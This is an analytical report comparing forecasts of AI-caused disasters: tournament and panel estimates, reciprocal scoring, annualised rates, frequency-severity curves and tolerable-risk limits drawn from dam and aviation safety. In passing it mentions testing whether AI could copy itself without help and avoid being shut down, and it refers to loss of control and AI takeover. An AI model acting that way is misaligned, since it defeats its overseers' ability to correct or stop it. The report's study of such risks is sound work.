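In 2024 Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record in online competitions, estimated the chance that various calamities would kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. That is far more deaths than a Chornobyl-sized catastrophe would cause. For asteroids and volcanoes, the group used the best model it could find. It had no such model for AI, so it combined six members' estimates of 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40% by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gave 9.7%. The median would have been 13% and the mean 17.3%.

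One member's notes show how someone could reach the highest answer. They gave a 40% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years, with a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrived and a 20% chance if it didn't, which makes 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20%, or 40%. They counted wars fought with AI, which another member wasn't sure belonged. Some of the spread may therefore come from members reading the question differently, which no averaging rule can fix. A third member wrote that their own view moved between 0.2% and 20%, and wondered about averaging their own answers. Combining those two figures gives 2.2% with the geometric mean of odds and 10.1% with the arithmetic mean.

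Choosing which forecasters to include can matter more than choosing a rule for combining their forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a Metaculus contest between AI forecasting programs and professional human forecasters. A team of the ten best programs scored −0.26 points, almost level with the humans, while a team of all 274 programs scored −12.08. The contest's questions resolve within months, which makes it possible to identify good programs, but nobody can identify the best forecasters of AI catastrophes in the same way.

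### Scoring forecasts for 2100

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, the Institute tried to reward accuracy on questions that may take the rest of the century to settle. Roughly half of the 169 participants were superforecasters and half were experts. They forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The Institute also gave prizes for participants' written explanations if they were good.

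For dates after 2030, the Institute used reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) for questions whose answers won't be known soon enough. In the basic version, an organiser splits skilled forecasters into two groups that can't confer. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast, and the organiser pays more for a smaller squared error. If the other group's median is 3%, someone who predicted 5% has a squared error of 2² = 4, and someone who predicted 10% has a squared error of 7² = 49. A forecaster who expects the others to be skilled and hard-working should expect their median to be near the truth, so her best prediction of it is her own best estimate of the truth.

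This reasoning fails if everyone expects the others to be lazy. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer, whichever it is. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, they can win only by doing it too.

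People may also leave out something that only they know, or collude with a friend in the other group. Large teams help with the first problem. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Someone who thinks the others are biased can also earn more by copying the bias, which is a harder problem to fix. The proposed remedy is to use forecasters with good track records, but nobody has a track record of forecasting a century ahead.

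Reciprocal scoring worked about as well as ordinary scoring in a test with 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and the price of oil. The researchers offered one group prizes for being close to the actual outcome, another prizes for being close to a panel of superforecasters, and a third no reward for accuracy. Their median scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively, where lower is better. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse on a second measure, which also took account of the ranges people gave. But the superforecasters themselves scored −0.87, so the people trying to match them were trying to match good forecasts, and nobody knows whether superforecasters' forecasts of AI disasters in 2100 are any good.

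### The two sides of the tournament

In the tournament, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. They could therefore disagree with the crowd without losing points, but their own beliefs didn't affect their reciprocal score. According to a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Institute, the median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median AI expert gave a 12% chance.

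People with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates. The median was 1.82% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 3% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. The superforecasters scored better than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

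Four months of argument hardly changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. This pattern doesn't prove bias, because anyone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it is far more capable would answer the same way.

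In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were experts worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the worried group. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31. The sceptics' median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said they had changed their estimates for reasons other than the project's arguments.

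Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main reason they disagreed. They also agreed about how capable AI would become. The median sceptic thought there was a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work, and the median worried expert thought there was an 88% chance. They disagreed about what would happen next, and how soon. The worried group expected that AI would replace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%.

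The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of humans had wiped out many large animals. The participants also looked for questions that would settle part of the dispute by 2030. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could do things like copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. Both sides expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

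### The record so far

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. An AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three on AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

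Multiplying each group's four probabilities together shows how well its forecasts fitted events. The experts' product is about 65 times the superforecasters', but the evidence that the experts understood AI progress better is much weaker than 65 to 1, because the four results are not independent. All four resulted from the same surprise, which was faster progress in language models.

Forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, so they do not always underestimate change. Superforecasters expected a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50.

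Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. The group median was much more accurate than a typical individual forecaster. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of the current trend, and even the median didn't beat the trend rule. Both rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, just as a forecaster who always predicts no disaster scores well until one occurs.

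LEAP forecasters have made the same mistake about AI. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that recent results suggest the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. A commenter pointed out that the test had only fifteen problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. The model still reached that score about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

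### From capabilities to disasters

A forecaster can misjudge what AI will be able to do and still be right about the harm it causes, because a disaster also depends on where companies use the AI, how it fails and how quickly people respond, which benchmarks don't measure.

Learning that AI has advanced faster than expected can also make forecasters who agreed about the risk of a catastrophe disagree. Suppose Alice gives a 90% chance that AI will soon be able to run power grids, and a 10% chance of a catastrophe if it can. Bob puts both chances at 30%. If neither sees any risk without that capability, both forecast a 9% chance of catastrophe. Once AI can run power grids, Alice should raise her forecast only to 10%, while Bob should raise his to 30%, even though Alice's prediction about the capability was more accurate.

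Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament who later answered a follow-up survey had originally put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. In the survey, Hadshar reports, they put it at 1% if AI could replace human labour in general by 2070. AI experts' estimates rose from 2% to 6% under the same assumption. If the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, their own answers imply a higher risk than they first gave, though still a lower one than the experts'.

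The superforecasters' good reputation also comes from forecasts over much shorter periods. A 2015 study found that they could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI systems have caught up with them on such short-range questions, but that doesn't mean AI can reliably forecast disasters in 2050. Alexander writes that when the Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

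### How long it takes to check a forecast of disaster

If someone makes a hundred separate forecasts of 70%, about seventy of the events should happen, and a large shortfall would show poor calibration. But when a hundred people forecast the same disaster, there is only one outcome to check, and in most years the disaster doesn't happen. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock et al., 2022) describes the field as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

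Feedback on forecasts of rare catastrophes is slow. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly rate of Chornobyl-sized catastrophes at 1% and another at 4%, roughly the rate implied by the LEAP experts' forecast. The chance of a year without one is e^(−0.01), or 99.0%, at the lower rate and e^(−0.04), or 96.1%, at the higher. Each such year therefore favours the lower rate by only e^0.03, or 1.03 to 1, and t such years favour it by e^(0.03t) to 1. The ratio reaches 20 to 1, which most people would find persuasive, after ln 20 / 0.03, or about 100, years.

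If no catastrophe happens by the end of 2050, the evidence for the lower rate will be only about 2 to 1. A single catastrophe would shift the odds by 4 to 1 in the other direction, enough to cancel out 46 years without one. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely before it happened would then give the higher one a probability of only 80%.

The calculation assumes a constant rate. If the second forecaster expects the danger to start low and grow, early years without a catastrophe are even weaker evidence against them. Checking takes longest for the largest disasters. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.01%, and experts put it at 0.35%. If no such disaster happens by then, the result will favour the superforecasters by about 1.003 to 1.

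Bold forecasts are much easier to check. Hinton forecast a "Chernobyl" by the end of 2027. If he meant a 95% chance and no such event happens, the evidence will favour a yearly rate of 4% over his forecast by 19 to 1. If he meant 60%, it will favour the 4% rate by only 2.4 to 1, so it would help to know which he meant.

### Quicker tests

Forecasters can learn more by asking about events that would come before a disaster. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction. They turned the answers into 75 questions, such as whether by 2030 AI systems will prevent at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their estimate of the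 chance of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen.

The answer to a good question could plausibly go either way and would change people's minds. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a disaster at 5%, and a warning sign has a 10% chance of appearing. If the sign appears, the forecast rises to 23%, and if it doesn't, the forecast falls to 3%. The average change is 0.1 × 18 + 0.9 × 2, or 3.6 percentage points. If a sign would raise the forecast to 80% but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing, the average change is 0.15 points.

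McCaslin and colleagues measured how informative each question was as a percentage of how informative it would be to learn the final answer. The best question, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response, scored 6.3%. The best of ten popular questions from forecasting platforms scored 0.28%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. Only 7% of the platforms' AI questions were about concrete harms, compared with 20% of the interview questions.

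These ratings measure what would change the minds of eight people who had to forecast very quickly. A question could score well and still be a poor guide to disasters if the forecasters are wrong about what leads to them. It is still informative that the best sign of extinction risk they found was a smaller disaster. For a Chornobyl-sized catastrophe, the equivalent would be an accident that did perhaps a hundredth of the damage.

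Accidents that cost at least $1 billion could test forecasters much faster than those that cost at least $100 billion. Suppose two forecasters estimate the yearly rate of the larger AI accidents at 1% and 4%, and both believe that losses follow a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1. They should then expect one and four accidents a year, respectively, that cost at least $1 billion. A single year without such an accident would favour the lower rate by e^3, or about 20 to 1, as strongly as a century without one of the larger accidents. A year with four of them would favour the higher rate by about 13 to 1.

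But that would test the forecasters' views on $1 billion accidents, and they would still be assuming how often such an accident grows a hundred times larger. If both used the nuclear exponent of 0.55 instead, one would expect a $1 billion accident every eight years and the other every two, and it would take about eight years without one to reach 20 to 1.

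## Comparing estimates with different thresholds and periods

The LEAP experts' 62% chance by the end of 2050 and the Metaculus users' 25% chance before 2032 correspond to nearly the same yearly rate. If p is the probability of at least one event in t years, the yearly rate is r = −ln(1 − p)/t. For the experts, −ln(0.38) is 0.968, and dividing by the 24.5 years from their survey to the end of 2050 gives 0.039, or 3.9% a year. For the Metaculus users, −ln(0.75) is 0.288, and dividing by seven years gives 4.1% a year. A rate is an expected number of events, so it is slightly higher than the chance of an event in any one year; a rate of 20%, for example, corresponds to an 18% chance.

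The table applies the formula to the main estimates, ordered by death threshold. One estimate does not appear earlier in the report. *Probability of AI caused disaster*, an early 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Manifold traders gave a 32% chance that AI would cause a million deaths or $100 billion in damage before 2030.

| Estimate | Respondents and statistic | Threshold | Causes and conditions | Period | Probability | Yearly rate |
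|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, mid-2026 | experts, median | 50 deaths or $100 billion in one event | any AI-driven event | 24.5 years | 62% | 3.9% |
| Metaculus, January 2025 | 135 users, weighted median | 100 deaths or $1 billion | malfunction only | 7 years | 75% | 20% |
| Metaculus, December 2024 | 36 users, weighted median | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | malfunction only | 7 years | 25% | 4.1% |
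| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | 120 specialists, mean | over 1 million deaths, $100 billion or comparable intangible harm | dangerous capabilities, including misuse; business as usual; losses may accumulate | 5 years | 21.5% | 4.8% |
| Manifold, early 2025 | traders, market price | 1 million deaths or $100 billion | includes misuse and war | about 5 years | 32% | 8% |
| Samotsvety, 2024 | 6 forecasters, geometric mean of odds | over 1 million deaths in one year | any, though members read it differently | 10 years | 9.7% | 1.0% |
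| LEAP, mid-2026 | experts, median | over 10% of humanity within five years | AI as direct cause; no scenario | 24.5 years | 2% | 0.08% |
| 2022 tournament | AI experts, median | over 10% of humanity within five years | AI as cause | 78 years | 12% | 0.16% |
| 2022 tournament | superforecasters, median | over 10% of humanity within five years | AI as cause | 78 years | 2.13% | 0.03% |

The last column assumes a constant rate, which clearly doesn't fit the tournament superforecasters' estimates. They gave a 0.01% chance by 2030, or about 0.001% a year, which leaves about 0.03% a year for the rest of the century, about 25 times as high. The LEAP experts' estimates fit the assumption better. The chances they gave of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2030, 2050 and 2100 all work out to between 0.07% and 0.08% a year.

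Converting estimates to annual rates can also change what they seem to show. Manifold traders gave a 44% chance that an AI disaster would kill a million people or do $1 trillion in damage before 2070. This is higher than the 32% for a smaller loss before 2030, and *Probability of AI caused disaster* takes the difference as a sign that traders expect a lot of the danger after 2030. But 44% over 45 years is only 1.3% a year, about a sixth of the rate for the earlier period, so the longer period could account for the whole increase.

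### The cluster near 4%

Three of the first four rates in the table are between 3.9% and 4.8%, but the forecasters were answering very different questions. An event can qualify with 50 deaths for LEAP and 1,000 for the larger Metaculus question, while the Delphi study requires over a million. LEAP and the Delphi study count disasters that people cause deliberately with AI, but Metaculus doesn't. Only the Delphi study lets losses build up over several years.

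Even if the three groups had the same view of the world, their rates would differ because their estimates cover different events. LEAP's event is broader, so its rate could equal that of the larger Metaculus event only if every AI disaster that killed fifty people also killed a thousand or did $200 billion in damage, and none involved misuse.

The Metaculus rules are narrower still. *Probability of AI caused disaster* points out that they require an AI system to behave unexpectedly and exclude disasters due to human negligence, such as failing to monitor the system properly. Inquiries into large accidents nearly always find some negligence of this kind. Chornobyl itself would be hard to count under a similar rule, because the crew had switched off some of the protections. Forecasters who gave 75% did not apply the rule strictly.

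The cluster also depends on the choice of figures. By October 2025, the Metaculus forecasts had risen to 80% for the smaller event and 40% for the larger, according to the related questions listed beside dschwarz and will_aldred's *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023). With 6.2 years left, those forecasts imply rates of 26% and 8.2% a year, so the larger event's rate had moved outside the cluster within a year. The Delphi figure in the table is the largest of the study's 24. False information, also among the study's five leading risks, has a rate of 2.7% a year. The rate for all the risks together is at least 4.8% a year, but it would be 13% or 38% under the two invented examples that gave totals of 49% and 85% over five years.

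Even within LEAP, the rates range from 1.8% for the public to 4.9% for superforecasters.

### LEAP and the Delphi study over the next five years

Over roughly the next five years, the Delphi specialists put the chance of a disaster from a single kind of risk at 21.5%, while the LEAP experts put the chance of any AI-driven event at 15%, even though the Delphi study's death threshold is 20,000 times as high. Any disaster that meets the higher threshold also meets the lower one, so it can't be more likely. Either the definitions differ in some other way or the panels disagree.

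The Delphi study and LEAP both use a financial threshold of $100 billion, and any single event that met the Delphi study's threshold for deaths or money would also meet LEAP's. The thresholds therefore can't explain why the Delphi figure is higher. Unless the panels really disagree, the extra probability must come from outcomes that LEAP leaves out, such as fraud losses that add up over five years or the collapse of democracy.

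As a rough calculation, suppose a quarter of the events the LEAP experts had in mind would do $100 billion in damage or kill a million people. That share is generous, since a threshold of fifty deaths is much easier to reach. The rate for all the LEAP events up to 2031 is about 3% a year, so the rate for these larger ones would be about 0.8% a year, or 4% over five years. The other 17 or 18 points of the Delphi figure would have to come from slow or intangible harm.

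Comparing LEAP's median with the Delphi study's mean could account for some of that. If the Delphi median for dangerous capabilities was, say, 12%, about eight points would remain unexplained. Differences in what the two studies count as a catastrophe could explain the rest if the typical specialist put two-thirds of the probability of catastrophe on outcomes that LEAP wouldn't count. That is possible, because seven of the ten areas of harm in the Delphi scale measure something other than deaths or dollars. People who specialise in dangerous capabilities may also be more worried than LEAP's broader panel.

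Somebody could calculate the median from the study's public data, but settling the rest would require asking both panels the same question.

### How fast the rate falls with size

The two Metaculus questions are easier to compare because they have the same deadline and the same rules about causes. The larger event must cause ten times as many deaths or 200 times as much damage as the smaller one, and its estimated rate is about a fifth as high.

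Subtracting the probability of passing a higher threshold from the probability of passing a lower one gives the chance that the *worst* disaster falls between them. *Probability of AI caused disaster* subtracts 25% from 80% and gets a 55% chance of a disaster before 2032 with between 100 and 1,000 deaths, or between $1 billion and $200 billion in damage. This leaves out cases where a medium-sized disaster happens as well as a larger one. There is a 20% chance of no disaster at all and a 75% chance of no large one, so if medium-sized and large disasters occur independently, the chance of no medium-sized one is 0.20/0.75, or 27%, and the chance of at least one is 73%.

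A fivefold fall in the rate is small for such a large increase in size. The implied Pareto exponent would be about 0.7 if all the events qualified by death toll, and about 0.3 if they all qualified by damage. The exponent of 1.4 found for terrorism would give a 25-fold fall over the same range of deaths, and the 0.55 found for nuclear accidents would give an 18-fold fall over the same range of damage.

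Metaculus users may believe that AI accidents grow unusually easily, perhaps because one fault can affect every copy of a model. They may also have paid little attention to the thresholds. The fivefold figure is also somewhat uncertain, since the rate falls only about threefold in the October 2025 figures, and in the earlier figures if one uses the means.

### The frequency-severity curve

Safety engineers plot this relationship as a frequency-severity curve, often called an F-N curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the value by ten. Suppose a chemical plant has an accident that kills one or more people once every 100 years on average, ten or more once every 1,000 years, and 100 or more once every 10,000 years. Its curve is a straight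 line with a slope of −1, falling one step for each step to the right.

The curve can't rise as the death threshold increases, because an accident that kills at least 100 people also kills at least ten. Estimates from Manifold's smaller markets have broken this rule. *Probability of AI caused disaster* found that traders gave a 56% chance to an AI disaster with at least 10,000 deaths before 2029 and a 55% chance to one with at least 1,000. Fewer than 15 people had bet in each market.

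The rates in the table also break the rule when ordered by deaths. They rise from 3.9% at 50 deaths to 20% at 100, then fall to 4.8% or 8% at a million. They make more sense when ordered by damage, with 20% at $1 billion and between 3.9% and 8% at $100 billion to $200 billion. LEAP's figure belongs in that second ordering only if its experts were thinking of $100 billion losses. The causes they named included transport accidents, which suggests that many of them had smaller losses in mind.

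Using one panel's answers for both ends of the curve avoids some of these problems. From the LEAP experts' smaller event to their larger one, the rate falls 48-fold and the number of deaths rises 16-million-fold, which gives a slope of about −0.23. Taken literally, this means that one in 48 AI disasters that reach the lower threshold would kill over a tenth of humanity.

No accident record looks anything like that. The experts were probably thinking of different kinds of event, such as a power grid failure for the smaller one and an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI for the larger. In that case the large disaster isn't an extreme version of the small ones, and a straight line between the two points doesn't describe a real pattern.

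This matters for the upper part of the Chornobyl-sized range. At 5,000 deaths, the straight line gives a rate of 1.4% a year, or a 28% chance by 2050. A slope of −1 from the same starting point gives the 1% chance calculated earlier. The answers to LEAP's two questions are therefore consistent with almost any chance between 1% and 28% for a disaster that kills thousands. Adding one question with a threshold of 5,000 deaths would narrow that range.

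### Expected loss

The simplest way to set a budget from a curve is to calculate the expected loss by multiplying each possible loss by its yearly rate and adding up the results. A disaster that does exactly $100 billion in damage and happens at a rate of 3.9% a year has an expected loss of $3.9 billion a year. A safety measure that halved the rate would be worth up to about $2 billion a year.

But LEAP's event could also be an accident that kills fifty people and does little other damage. At Manifold's $10 million per death, the expected loss is then about $20 million a year. The same 62% forecast therefore justifies budgets that differ by a factor of 200. Both loss estimates are minimums, because a disaster can far exceed the threshold.

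Very large disasters account for most expected deaths even when they are unlikely. A 0.08% annual chance of 800 million deaths amounts to about 660,000 expected deaths a year, compared with two for a 3.9% annual chance of an accident that kills fifty people. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models how much a benevolent planner would give up to avoid human extinction after an AI takeover. The planner would give up a great deal even if extinction is unlikely, and may prefer not to build such an AI if the risk can't be eliminated.

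That result assumes a limit on how much good extra wealth can do. Without that limit, enough economic growth can outweigh the risk of extinction, though the planner still spends heavily to reduce it. The model leaves out accidents and misuse, so it can't be used to estimate how much to spend on preventing a Chornobyl-sized catastrophe.

Expected loss is also the same for a steady loss of $3.9 billion a year and one $100 billion disaster every 26 years. An insurer could easily survive the steady loss but go bankrupt from the disaster, which is one reason regulators set separate limits on large accidents.

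### Tolerable-risk limits

Britain's Health and Safety Executive published a limit of this kind in its 2001 guidance, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. The risk from an industrial site is intolerable if accidents that kill fifty or more people are expected there more often than once in 5,000 years, and the operator normally has to reduce the risk or stop. Below that limit, the operator must keep making improvements until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. Once the risk is very low, the regulator usually requires no further improvements.

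Other regulators use different criteria. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for core damage less than once in 10,000 years per reactor. Dutch planners have used a line with a slope of −2, so an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be a hundred times rarer. They consider one accident with 100 deaths worse than ten accidents with ten deaths each.

LEAP uses the same threshold of fifty deaths as the British limit, and its rate of 3.9% a year is almost 200 times the British 0.02%. However, the British limit applies to one site, while LEAP's forecast covers every AI system in the world. Two hundred chemical plants that only just met the limit would together have such an accident at a rate of 4% a year. To apply the limit to AI, somebody would have to decide what counts as a site, such as a model, a company or a power grid that uses AI.

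Saeri and colleagues make the stronger claim that, under many frameworks, a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" and would probably require action to reduce it. They cite the guidelines of two American agencies that manage dams, the Bureau of Reclamation and the Army Corps of Engineers.

A 10% chance over five years is a rate of 2.1% a year. The dam guidelines have long used a yearly failure probability of 1 in 10,000 as a reference level, so 2.1% is about 200 times as high. The guidelines also limit the average loss of life to less than one death per thousand years for each dam. To meet that limit, a dam that would kill a million people if it failed would have to fail less than once in a billion years. If the Delphi experts were thinking of a million deaths, their estimates are millions of times above that level, but if they were thinking of financial losses,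 a limit on deaths doesn't apply.

Neil Thompson, the study's senior author, told MIT Sloan that nuclear power and aviation would also treat risks at this level as intolerable. That is true of a single reactor or flight, but countries tolerate larger risks from whole industries. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) gives a rough count of three serious airline accidents a year. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette estimate the chance of a nuclear accident on the scale of Fukushima at 0.5% to 1.2% a year worldwide, and many governments still keep their reactors running. The Delphi study's 4.8% for dangerous capabilities is four to ten times that rate, for a similar financial loss. That excess is a good reason to worry, but it is far smaller than the comparison with one dam suggests.

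Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, suggests aviation's rate of serious accidents as a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species. Three serious accidents in a year with 100,000 flights a day is about one per 10 million flights. He doesn't say what the AI equivalent of a flight is. If it is a year, even the tournament superforecasters' 0.03% is about 2,800 times too high. If it is a single conversation with a chatbot, the limit would allow many disasters.

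### Applying the limits to expert beliefs

Engineers can estimate a dam's risk partly from records of floods and other dam failures. A forecast about AI is mostly a degree of belief, so one can object to holding the two to the same limit. Saeri and colleagues call 10% intolerable, which is hard to reconcile with their concessions that their figures summarise beliefs, "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that 10% isn't an objective threshold.

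Their survey also couldn't have measured a risk as low as the dam limit. A rate of 1 in 10,000 a year is 0.05% over five years. If the experts divided their 100 points in whole numbers, the smallest nonzero answer was 1%, so the average could be that low only if at least 19 in 20 of them gave catastrophe zero. Almost any risk that a few experts were unwilling to rule out would therefore be classed as intolerable. Even the 5% floor in the study's results is a hundred times the limit.

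Price answers the general objection that the probabilities used in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and that experts often have to derive them from qualitative assessments. Waiting for better numbers also carries risks when somebody has to make a decision. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a shuttle, while the engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the chance at about 1 in 100. Neither group had hundreds of launches to count. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions, and two ended in disaster, a rate of 1 in 68, which is close to the engineers' estimate.

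But the managers had also relied on judgement, and they were wrong by a factor of about 1,500. As Price acknowledges, the engineers who warned about *Challenger* had worked on the part that failed, and researchers who warn about future AI don't have that kind of experience with it.

Dam safety supports his reply better than the shuttle does. Nobody has statistics on how often a particular old embankment starts to leak, so the two American agencies' manual on risk analysis has a chapter on getting subjective probabilities from experts. Engineers therefore already compare judgements with the 1 in 10,000 level. But they first inspect the dam, then divide the failure into steps and estimate the probability of each, while the Delphi experts gave a single distribution for all the harm that dangerous capabilities might cause.

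Some of that imprecision doesn't matter if an estimate is far enough above the limit. An estimate 200 times the limit could be 100 times too high, and the risk would still be intolerable. This reasoning holds if the error multiplies a real risk, but not if the estimate comes mostly from people's reluctance to write zero.

Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it, so people who dismiss the risk of human extinction should carry most of the burden of proof. Critics of such reasoning say that it would forbid almost anything, since one can always imagine a disaster bad enough. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for AI disasters are far from tiny. That is true for a Chornobyl-sized catastrophe, where the rates in the table are several percent a year, but the cost of prevention matters more because the loss is smaller.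 A regulation that cost $50 billion a year would be a bad way to avoid an expected loss of $3.9 billion, unless it also made much larger disasters less likely.
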